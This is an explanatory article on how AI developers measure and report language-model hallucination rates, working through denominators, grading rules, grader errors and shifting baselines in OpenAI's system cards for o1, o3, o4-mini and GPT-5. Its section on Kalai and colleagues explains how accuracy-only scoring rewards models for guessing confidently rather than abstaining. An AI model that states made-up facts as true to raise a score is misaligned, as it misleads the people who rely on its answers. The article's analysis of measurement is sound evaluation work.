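# Confounds in developer-reported hallucination rates across model generations

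## What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false statement of fact that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as true. Language models can produce fluent, confident text on subjects where they lack the facts. Their developers measure how often this happens and publish the results in system cards, which report a model's safety and behaviour tests at release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers "a set of pre-deployment evaluations", which are tests run before release.

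Developers write these cards about their own products. They choose the tests, run them and decide which figures to print, often beside those for an older model. In many cards, they report that the new model hallucinates less than the last one. How much that comparison means depends partly on what the rate counts, and people in the field use "hallucination rate" for several different quantities.

A factual test consists of a question, the model's answer, a grader and a score. One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader, itself a language model, compares the answer with the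 reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. So is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because SimpleQA's rules count a contradiction of the reference as incorrect even when it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does a suggestion to look the match up online. The score is calculated from the number of answers in each category.

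A response is an abstention when the model declines to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Test designers differ on where to draw the lines between right, wrong and abstained. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, has a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. A grader using SimpleQA's three grades would have to mark that answer as right, wrong or abstained.

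### Three rates from one set of answers

Every short-answer hallucination rate has the wrong answers on top of the fraction. What goes underneath varies.

- The error share of all questions divides wrong answers by every question asked. It estimates how often a person who puts such a question to the model will receive a false answer.
- The error share of attempts divides wrong answers by right and wrong answers together and leaves abstentions out. It estimates the chance that an answer is false, once the model has given one.
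- The guess rate divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which means wrong answers plus abstentions. It estimates how often the model makes something up when it does not have the right answer.

Each of these rates is called a "hallucination rate" somewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the term for the error share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark with questions drawn from a knowledge graph, uses it for a version of the error share of attempts, in which the denominator is total responses minus abstentions. Artificial Analysis uses it for the guess rate, and Jackson and colleagues also include partly correct answers in the denominator. Wei and colleagues avoid the term for their own metrics and report "correct given attempted", which is 100% minus the error share of attempts.

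Results for two small OpenAI reasoning models show how much the denominator of a hallucination rate matters. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, and it tested both on SimpleQA without web access. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post for general readers, reports that o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. If only the questions each model answered are counted, the error rates are about 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

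| Rate | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Fall in percentage points | Old rate divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error share of all questions | 75 of 100, or 75% | 26 of 100, or 26% | 49 | 2.9 |
| Error share of attempts | 75 of 99, or 76% | 26 of 48, or 54% | 22 | 1.4 |
| Guess rate | 75 of 76, or 99% | 26 of 78, or 33% | 65 | 3.0 |

A writer could truthfully report from the same graded answers that hallucinations fell by 65 points or by 22. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, went down slightly. The big change is that the newer model declines about half the questions, and when it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right. A reader who sees only "26%" could easily suppose that three answers in four are correct, when the actual figure is 22 out of 48.

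The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. GPT-4o's error rate is about three times Claude 3 Haiku's as a share of all questions, but lower as a share of attempted questions, at about 61% against 79%.

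None of the three rates is simply the right one. A model that declined every question would be useless, yet it would score zero on both the error share of all questions and the guess rate, and its error share of attempts would be undefined. The guess rate also ignores how much the model knows. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a guess rate of 100%, the same as a model that gets everything wrong. That fairly describes what the model does when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will mislead anyone.

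### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The pair of OpenAI models also illustrates an argument that the company's researchers made in September 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should always guess, because a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while a blank scores zero. Similarly, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher on accuracy.

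Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but on their reading its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that developers who choose between versions of a model partly on such scores end up favoring models that guess when unsure.

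They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

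*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports experiments with a crude safeguard on four leading models. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, going by the published scores, the safeguard cut wrong answers from roughly 44% of all questions to 14%, but also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. The same trade-off appeared in all four models. Anyone who judged the safeguard by accuracy alone would reject it, though the experiment cannot show that developers actually reason this way.

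The same researchers also re-ran the two small models, and the result affects how to read a reported decline. With the plain question, GPT-5-mini (the API name for gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and gave no answer to 2.6%. The researchers then added an instruction saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7% and its abstentions fell to 1.5%, while o4-mini's wrong answers rose only to 79.3%. The gap between the two models' wrong-answer rates shrank from 56 points to less than three.

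Most of the difference between these two models therefore comes from how readily they answer an ordinary prompt, and very little comes from what they know. Most people don't tell a chatbot how harshly they will judge a mistake, as Kalai and colleagues concede. For them, a model that holds back by default produces far fewer falsehoods, although a single added instruction can undo this improvement.

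### Rates for long answers

Errors are easy to count when the questions are short, but a biography or a page of medical advice may contain dozens of factual claims, some right and some wrong. Two rates are common for such answers. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. Kalai and colleagues take the response-level view in their 2025 theory, counting any answer that contains a falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for open-ended prompts.

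A model's response-level and claim-level hallucination rates can differ widely. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower those figures, but a model that writes longer answers will still usually have a higher response-level rate, even if its individual claims are no less reliable. Padding lowers the claim-level rate. If an answer has two false claims out of 20, adding 20 safe, true claims halves the rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader still gets both false claims.

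Hallucination rates also differ in how severe an error must be to count. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted claims with minor or major errors in its claim-level rate, but only answers with at least one major error in its response-level rate. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two principal GPT-5 models, had a claim-level rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's and 44% fewer answers with a major error. Both percentages come from one test on one kind of prompt. OpenAI used the same two measures in its system card for GPT-5.2.

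### Confounds, within a card and across cards

A confound is anything other than the model that differs between two measurements and can change the result. The denominator becomes a confound when a reader takes o4-mini's guess rate (99%) from one document and its successor's errors as a share of all questions (26%) from another, then subtracts one from the other. The questions, prompt wording, grader and configuration can also be confounds. Configuration means the settings under which the model runs: web access, reasoning effort, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and snapshot (the dated version of the model). Another confound is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data or in pages it can search during the test.

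Confounds can move a figure even when the model's name stays the same. In OpenAI's table, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of SimpleQA questions and abstained on 52%; in the 2026 re-run, it was wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. The researchers reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, with its default settings and with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The published figures are not enough to identify which detail of the set-up made the difference. Five points is small compared with a fall from 75% to 26%, but large compared with many of the changes that developers report between models. Those changes may therefore be partly due to the measurement rather than the model.

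The answer depends first on where the two numbers come from. An across-card comparison uses figures from two different system cards, so any of the confounds just listed can affect it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on harmful requests, that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones because graders, datasets and evaluations change over time. The same reasoning applies to hallucination tests.

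A 2025 case shows how the choice of baseline can affect a comparison even when little has changed. OpenAI's August card gives gpt-5-main an error share of 47% on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives 49% for the August 15 version of GPT-5 and 52% for the October 3 version. The October version's error share is therefore five points higher than the figure in the August card, but only three points higher than the addendum's figure for August 15. The two-point difference may come from a mid-August update to the model, a change in the test, or chance, and the published numbers are not enough to separate these causes.

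The addendum's two figures are a within-card comparison, meaning that both come from a single card. This kind of comparison works best with a re-run predecessor, an older model that the developer tests again with the new card's questions and grader. The question set, benchmark version and grader then can't explain a difference between the figures, provided the developer held them fixed.

Several confounds remain even so. The older model may have changed since its release. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from the values at launch. The two models may run at different levels of reasoning effort. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent data, so it is more likely to have seen leaked test answers. The developer may have picked questions on which older models did badly, which favours the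 new model. A grader can also be stricter with one model's style of answer than with another's. Finally, the gap can depend on the wording of the prompt, even when both models receive the same one. Between o4-mini and its successor, it was 56 points under one wording and less than three under another.

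## OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

Many system cards report that hallucinations have fallen, but OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports a rise. It compares two reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, with an older one, o1. On PersonQA, a private OpenAI set of questions and publicly available facts about people, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Accuracy was 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini, so o3 gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones.

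OpenAI had expected a poor result from o4-mini, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It explained o3's result by saying the model "tends to make more claims overall", some accurate and some hallucinated, but added the cause needed more research.

The press mostly read the figures as a loss of reliability. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* included OpenAI's explanation but emphasized that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* drew a conclusion about "real-world applications", although OpenAI describes PersonQA as a test that aims to elicit hallucinations. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) gave a range of 33% to 79% for the new models and called this significantly higher than for earlier ones. The 79% is o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA,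 a test on which OpenAI had reported 90% for an earlier small model, GPT-4o-mini, four months before.

Willison (2025), in his blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, found the change from 16% to 33% interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines. The passage he quoted on April 21 contains only the PersonQA results. OpenAI's current text of the card also includes SimpleQA results, where the rate rose much less, from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3.

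### What the rate divides by

In the April card, OpenAI defined the hallucination rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated", with no denominator. It also wrote that PersonQA measures "accuracy on attempted answers", which suggests that accuracy and the hallucination rate are both shares of attempts. They can't both be, because if every attempt is either right or wrong, the two would add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%.

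Both figures are most likely shares of all questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses the term that way, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three months after the o3 card, defines the rate with the question "did the model answer the question incorrectly". If so, the remainder is the share of questions the model didn't answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Error share of attempts | Guess rate |
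|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

o3 has the highest guess rate of the three models. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about four times in five instead of declining, whereas o1 usually declined.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people, so part of the remainder could be privacy refusals, which are weak evidence of whether a model declines questions it would get wrong. "More claims" could mean longer answers with more facts as well as more questions answered. If OpenAI divided errors by attempts but correct answers by all questions, the whole doubling would be a rise in errors per attempt, and wrong answers would have gone from about 9% of all questions to 29%. OpenAI's later definitions make that method unlikely but don't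 rule it out.

### More answers and more errors per answer

The share of all questions answered incorrectly equals the share attempted multiplied by the share of attempts that were incorrect. For o1 that is 63% × 25.4% = 16%, and for o3 it is 92% × 35.9% = 33%. From o1 to o3, the share attempted rose by a factor of 1.46 and the share of attempts that were incorrect rose by a factor of 1.41, which together give the 2.06-fold rise in the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

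About half of the doubling from o1 to o3 comes from answering more often, and about half from being wrong more often when answering. The exact split depends slightly on which factor is changed first. With o3's 92% attempt rate and o1's error share, the hallucination rate would be 23%, so answering more often would account for 7 of the 17 points. If the error share is changed first, answering more often accounts for 10 points. The average is about 9 points for answering more often and 8 for being wrong more often when answering.

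Splitting the totals this way doesn't establish that o3 was less reliable than o1 on the questions o1 attempted. A model that declines some questions presumably declines the hardest ones. When its successor attempts them too, the share of attempts that are wrong rises even if nothing has changed on the easier questions. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions in every 100 that o1 attempted, it would have got 12 right and 17 wrong among the 29 extra ones, and the entire rise would come from answering more questions.

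If o3 attempted all 63 questions that o1 attempted, the published totals are consistent with o3 making anywhere from 4 to 33 errors on them, compared with o1's 16. Narrowing this range would require results for individual questions, which OpenAI didn't publish.

The SimpleQA results in the same card show the same pattern, but smaller. The o1 model left 9% of questions unanswered, and o3 left none. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose only from 48% to 51%, and about two-thirds of the seven-point increase in the overall hallucination rate comes from answering more questions.

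Whether o3 behaves worse than o1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points, and o1 scores higher when it loses more. Someone who checks every answer might well prefer o3, but someone who pastes answers into a biography without checking should prefer o1.

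### The same models in other cards

The doubling also depends on which o1 figure is the baseline. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 20% and accuracy of 55% for o1. OpenAI gave the same figures in February 2025 in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), on a large model without the reasoning training. By April, o1's reported hallucination rate was 16% and its accuracy was 47%.

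The table below lists these results alongside those from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), the ChatGPT agent card and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download. Each pair of numbers is accuracy followed by hallucination rate, in percent.

| Card | Older models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o 50 / 30; GPT-4o-mini 28 / 52; o1-preview 55 / 23 | o1 55 / 20; o1-mini 20 / 27 |
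| o3-mini, January 2025 | "GPT 4o-mini" 28.4 / 52.4; o1-mini 19.6 / 27.4 | o3-mini 21.7 / 14.8 |
| Deep research, February 25, 2025 | GPT-4o 50 / 30; o1 55 / 20; o3-mini 22 / 15 | deep research 86 / 13 |
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | GPT-4o 28 / 52; o1 55 / 20 | GPT-4.5 78 / 19 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o1 47 / 16 | o3 59 / 33; o4-mini 36 / 48 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | o3 with browsing 96.6 / 2.4 | ChatGPT agent 94.3 / 4.3 |
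| gpt-oss, August 2025 | o4-mini 35.6 / 36.1 | gpt-oss-120b 29.8 / 49.1; gpt-oss-20b 15.5 / 53.2 |

Measured against o1's earlier figure of 20%, the rise to o3 is 13 points, or 1.65-fold, rather than a doubling. The breakdown also changes, with about 40% of the rise coming from more frequent answering and 60% from more errors per answer. Between OpenAI's December and April tests of o1, the share of errors among attempted answers hardly moved (27% and 25%), while the share of questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly grew from 25% to 37%. The o1 that OpenAI tested in April apparently declined to answer more often than the one it tested in December. OpenAI offers only a general caveat, which it later repeated in the GPT-5 card, that live models may have changed since launch. That could explain the difference, but so could a change to the questions or the grader.

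GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 30% in the deep research card but 52% in the GPT-4.5 card, published two days later. Its accuracy drops from 50% to 28%. The later figures are identical to those OpenAI had published for GPT-4o-mini in December, so the most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. The o3-mini card may have caused the mix-up, because OpenAI wrote there that the table showed GPT-4o but headed the column "GPT 4o-mini".

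GPT-4.5's hallucination rate of 19% is 11 points below GPT-4o's correct rate of 30% but 33 points below the mistaken 52%, so the error tripled the apparent improvement. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter article, repeated the 52%. Techzine, writing after o3's release, quotes the GPT-4.5 system card as giving a rate of 30% for GPT-4o, so OpenAI seems to have corrected the card by then.

The largest unexplained shift is in o4-mini's results. Its hallucination rate was 48% in April and 36.1% in August, with accuracy at 36% both times. The share of answers counted as neither right nor wrong therefore rose by about 12 points. A corrected answer key fits this pattern poorly, because it would normally turn some wrong answers into right ones. A version of the model that abstains more, or a grader that counts more answers as abstentions, would fit better. OpenAI gives no reason for the change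 in the gpt-oss card.

A shift of that size can create or erase a difference between models. In the August tests, gpt-oss-120b's hallucination rate was 13 points higher than o4-mini's, but it was only one point higher than o4-mini's April rate.

Web access has a much larger effect than any of these. o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 33% without browsing and 2.4% with it. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI explained that the figures in the o3 card came from runs without browsing, so it compared the agent with the browsing version of o3. The agent's rate was 4.3%, slightly worse than o3's with browsing. Comparing the agent's July figure with o3's 33% from April would instead suggest a nearly eightfold improvement.

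### A test that outsiders cannot run

Willison noted in April 2025 that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. In the cards, OpenAI describes the set as covering 18 categories of facts about people and mentions a question about the children of a well-known person. None of the cards in the table states how many questions there are, how the grader decides that an answer is wrong, or whether the set has changed.

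Keeping the questions private stops developers from accidentally training on copies posted online, although OpenAI could still tune its models toward a test that it runs repeatedly. But outsiders can't run the test on o1 and o3 themselves, or look at the questions that o3 attempted and o1 declined.

People outside OpenAI can't check the answer key. OpenAI's own review found that its 13% hallucination rate for deep research was overstated because some reference answers were out of date. For example, the model could correctly name more of a person's children than the key listed, and the grader would count the answer as an error. An outdated key penalizes a model that finds current information more than one that repeats older facts, so it could distort a comparison between generations, but only OpenAI can measure by how much.

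Readers also can't judge how much of a difference is due to chance without knowing the number of questions. If PersonQA had 200 questions, the 95% margin around o1's 16% would be about five points either way. With 2,000 questions, it would be under two. That margin reflects chance in which questions were included, and repeated runs on the same questions would usually vary less. The rise from 16% to 33% is too large to be due to chance on a test of either size, but the four-point difference between o1's two figures is harder to interpret.

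OpenAI still reported PersonQA results in the gpt-oss card in August 2025. In its October addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI evaluated hallucinations with SimpleQA and referred readers to the original card for its work on newer tests.

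## The new graders and test sets in the GPT-5 system card

In the hallucination section of its GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, OpenAI kept SimpleQA but replaced PersonQA with a test on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and two public sets of open-ended questions, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact consists of questions that a language model wrote to elicit details about a specific object, such as a person or place, or a broad concept. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people. The card compares gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3 on all of these tests, so each comparison is within a single card.

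Long answers have no single reference answer, so OpenAI needed a grader that could check facts on its own. OpenAI chose o3 for the public test sets.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The grading has two steps. First, o3 reads the prompt and the answer and lists every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence, with names in place of pronouns, and a repeated claim is listed only once. OpenAI's example turns two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is an American politician and that he is an attorney. A long answer may yield up to 100 claims.

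Another instance of o3 then checks the claims in batches of ten, using the prompt, the full answer and up to three web searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and gives links and snippets as evidence. If a page contradicts a claim as listed but not the original answer, o3 should not count an error, so that mistakes in listing the claims don't count against the tested model.

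OpenAI reports the claim-level rate but doesn't explain how it counts claims marked "unsure". If 5 claims in 100 are false and 10 are unsure, the rate could be 5% (counting the unsure claims as correct), 5.6% (leaving them out) or 15% (counting them as errors). The last method is unlikely because the lowest published rates are under 1%.

OpenAI ran these tests with and without web access for the tested model, and the grading rules differ slightly between the two. A model that can't search may write that no reliable information about a person is available. This can be false, because the information may be online, but it is close to admitting that the model doesn't know. OpenAI told the grader to ignore such statements when browsing was off.

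For the test on ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI instead used an unnamed language model with web access to look for major and minor factual errors in each response. Human raters independently judged claims the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", and took this as a reason to trust it.

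### How far the rate fell from o3 to gpt-5-thinking

The production figures below come from OpenAI's chart for ChatGPT-style prompts, and the public test set figures come from its charts with and without browsing.

| Test and rate | Web access | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Old rate divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, questions answered wrongly | Off | 46% | 40% | 1.15 |
| Production prompts, claims with any error | On | 12.7% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
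| Production prompts, responses with a major error | On | 22.0% | 4.8% | 4.6 |
| LongFact concepts, false claims | On | 4.5% | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| LongFact objects, false claims | On | 5.1% | 0.8% | 6.4 |
| FActScore, false claims | On | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.7 |
| LongFact concepts, false claims | Off | 5.9% | 1.1% | 5.4 |
| LongFact objects, false claims | Off | 7.9% | 1.4% | 5.6 |
| FActScore, false claims | Off | 24.2% | 3.7% | 6.5 |

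The reduction ranges from 13% on SimpleQA to about 85% on biographies without browsing. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, uses figures from the upper part of this range. It states that GPT-5's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, and that its hallucination rate on LongFact and FActScore was about a sixth of o3's. The 80% figure matches the response-level result, for which OpenAI counted only major errors, but the post omits the word "major".

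Much of the spread comes from the type of question. On SimpleQA, a model must either give a single fact or decline to answer. On that test, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and o3 answered 54%. Gpt-5-thinking left about 5% unanswered, while o3 left none, and this accounts for most of the six-point fall in wrong answers. In a biography, a model chooses which facts to include and can leave out a doubtful date without anyone noticing. Two models with similar knowledge can therefore have very different error rates.

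Results from the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini support this explanation. It answered only 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its error rate on biographies without browsing was 3.7%, the same as gpt-5-thinking's. A model that can recall far fewer facts can match a larger one's claim-level error rate if it limits its claims to facts it can recall.

Web access has a large effect on the rates. On biographies, browsing cut o3's rate from 24.2% to 5.7%, a larger change in percentage points than any difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking with browsing on. On LongFact concepts, it cut o3's rate only from 5.9% to 4.5%, perhaps because general concepts appear often enough in training data for models to know them. In every row for the public sets, o3's rate is five to seven times gpt-5-thinking's, because both models had the same access. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with browsing to o3 without it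 would show a 24-fold improvement on biographies.

Answer length matters less in comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3. On production prompts, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, these counts and the error rates imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 were wrong, and o3 made 8.8, of which 1.1 were wrong. If o3's answers had been as short as gpt-5-thinking's, with the same chance of a major error per claim, its response-level rate would have been roughly 19% instead of 22%.

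Length therefore can't explain why the response-level rate fell 4.6-fold while the claim-level rate fell only 2.8-fold. Either a larger share of o3's errors were major, or gpt-5-thinking's errors were concentrated in fewer answers. The first possibility depends on how the grader separates major errors from minor ones, and OpenAI doesn't publish the grader's criteria.

Length had more effect on the faster models. The claim-level rate was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. Because gpt-5-main also wrote fewer claims, the number of wrong claims in an average answer fell by about 38%. OpenAI gives no claim counts for LongFact and FActScore, so a low error rate on those tests could come from short, safe answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five training methods meant to make models more factual and reports an extreme case. One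 method produced biographies with the highest share of supported claims, 37% against 35% for the untrained model, but its answers contained only 0.6 claims on average, compared with nearly 28 for the untrained model.

The size of the improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. Without browsing, GPT-4o had error rates of 0.9% and 1.1% on the two LongFact sets, slightly lower than those of gpt-5-thinking. The LongFact objects figure also appears in a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. On biographies, GPT-4o's 5.6% was higher than gpt-5-thinking's 3.7% but lower than the 6.9% of gpt-5-main, the model that OpenAI lists as its successor. The more-than-fivefold improvement is thus relative to o3, whose rates were unusually high. When the model could neither reason nor browse, there was little or no progress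 on these sets since GPT-4o.

The models rank differently on another task. In the same report, the researcher Akari Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many academic citations as GPT-4o, though it still got 39% of them wrong. A citation, like a SimpleQA answer, has to match one particular record, so a model has little room to substitute facts it is more likely to get right.

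The SimpleQA baseline also changed between system cards, as o1's PersonQA figures had. OpenAI reported o3's error share as 51% in April and 46% in August. Measured from the April figure, the fall would be 11 points instead of six.

### What an imperfect grader does to a rate

A grader can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false claim, or it can reject a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it marks false, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. The rate it reports is then:

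observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97. In every 100 claims, the grader flags 1.6 of the 2 false ones and about 2.9 of the 98 true ones. The observed hallucination rate is therefore 4.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged claims are true. A new grader with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.99 would flag only about one true claim in every 100, which would lower the observed rate to 2.6%, a fall of more than 40% with no change in the model.

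False alarms matter so much because true claims vastly outnumber false ones. As models improve, the grader's errors can make up a growing share of the measured rate, and a change of grader between two system cards can then be mistaken for a difference between model generations. OpenAI restated GPT-5's rates in its system card for GPT-5.2.

Grader errors usually distort comparisons less within one card, where the models share a grader. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, false alarms add roughly the same amount to both rates and make them look more alike than they are. The true ratio between o3's rate and gpt-5-thinking's would then be at least as large as the published one. The lowest rates also limit how often the grader can have raised false alarms. Since gpt-5-thinking's rate on LongFact concepts was 0.7%, o3, as the grader, can't have rejected more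 than about 0.7% of that model's true claims.

The greater danger is a grader that makes errors at different rates for the two models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through an example with a pass/fail grader. The old system's true pass rate is 63% and the new one's is 65%. The grader passes 90% of the old system's good outputs but only 87% of the new one's, and it fails 95% of bad outputs from either. The observed pass rate therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point, although the true rate has risen by two points. Testing on more questions would make this wrong result look more certain.

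### How accurate model graders are on factual claims

In recent tests, the accuracy of model graders depends on the claims, the evidence and the labels. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and had three professional annotators judge each one. Given the text of the web page containing the evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 74.1% of claims and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 74.6%.

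These figures are for a hard version of the task. The graders had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and about a third of the test claims belonged in the last category. All six models in the study were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, which matter most to the user, than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5, for example, was 67% accurate on direct claims and 77% accurate on supplementary ones. The gap was statistically significant for only three of the six models.

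Niwa and colleagues also tested graders that saw the whole answer, as o3 did in OpenAI's procedure. This made little difference for the two commercial models, but four smaller open models accepted many more claims. One of them went from accepting 54% of claims to 93%.

Amatya and colleagues examined the opposite error. Their automatic checker, VeriScore, extracts claims and compares each with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no supporting evidence. OpenAI's "unsure" option should prevent many of these errors, but only if o3 uses it when a search fails.

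Small changes in procedure also affected the results. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Two runs of the claim-listing step gave identical lists for fewer than half of the responses. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the grader changed up to a third of the labels. The two largest differences between models remained, however, which suggests that a large difference is more reliable than an absolute rate.

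*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its production grader found real errors that people had missed. In that study, graders with search tools matched the reference judgments on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The study suggests time limits and fatigue as possible reasons. It also found that GPT-4o's agreement with the reference judgments rose from 63% to 78% when only the prompt and the method of reading its verdict changed, so a good result for one grading setup is weak evidence of how well another will work.

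A model grader and a human may also disagree because they apply different standards. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several model graders with a human annotator on 102 claims and found agreement of 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, which the study attributes to a stricter reading of what counts as overstated. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a smaller set, so 75% is low but not unreasonably so.

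OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the claims for its human raters, but the published numbers suggest that the sample was unusual. Its grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. In an ordinary sample, claims that only the grader marked as wrong could therefore account for at most 13 of the 25 disagreements per 100 claims. In the other 12 or more, only people would have found an error, which is unlikely if the grader finds more errors than people do. OpenAI more likely deliberately included many claims that the grader had rejected, or drew the sample from weaker models.

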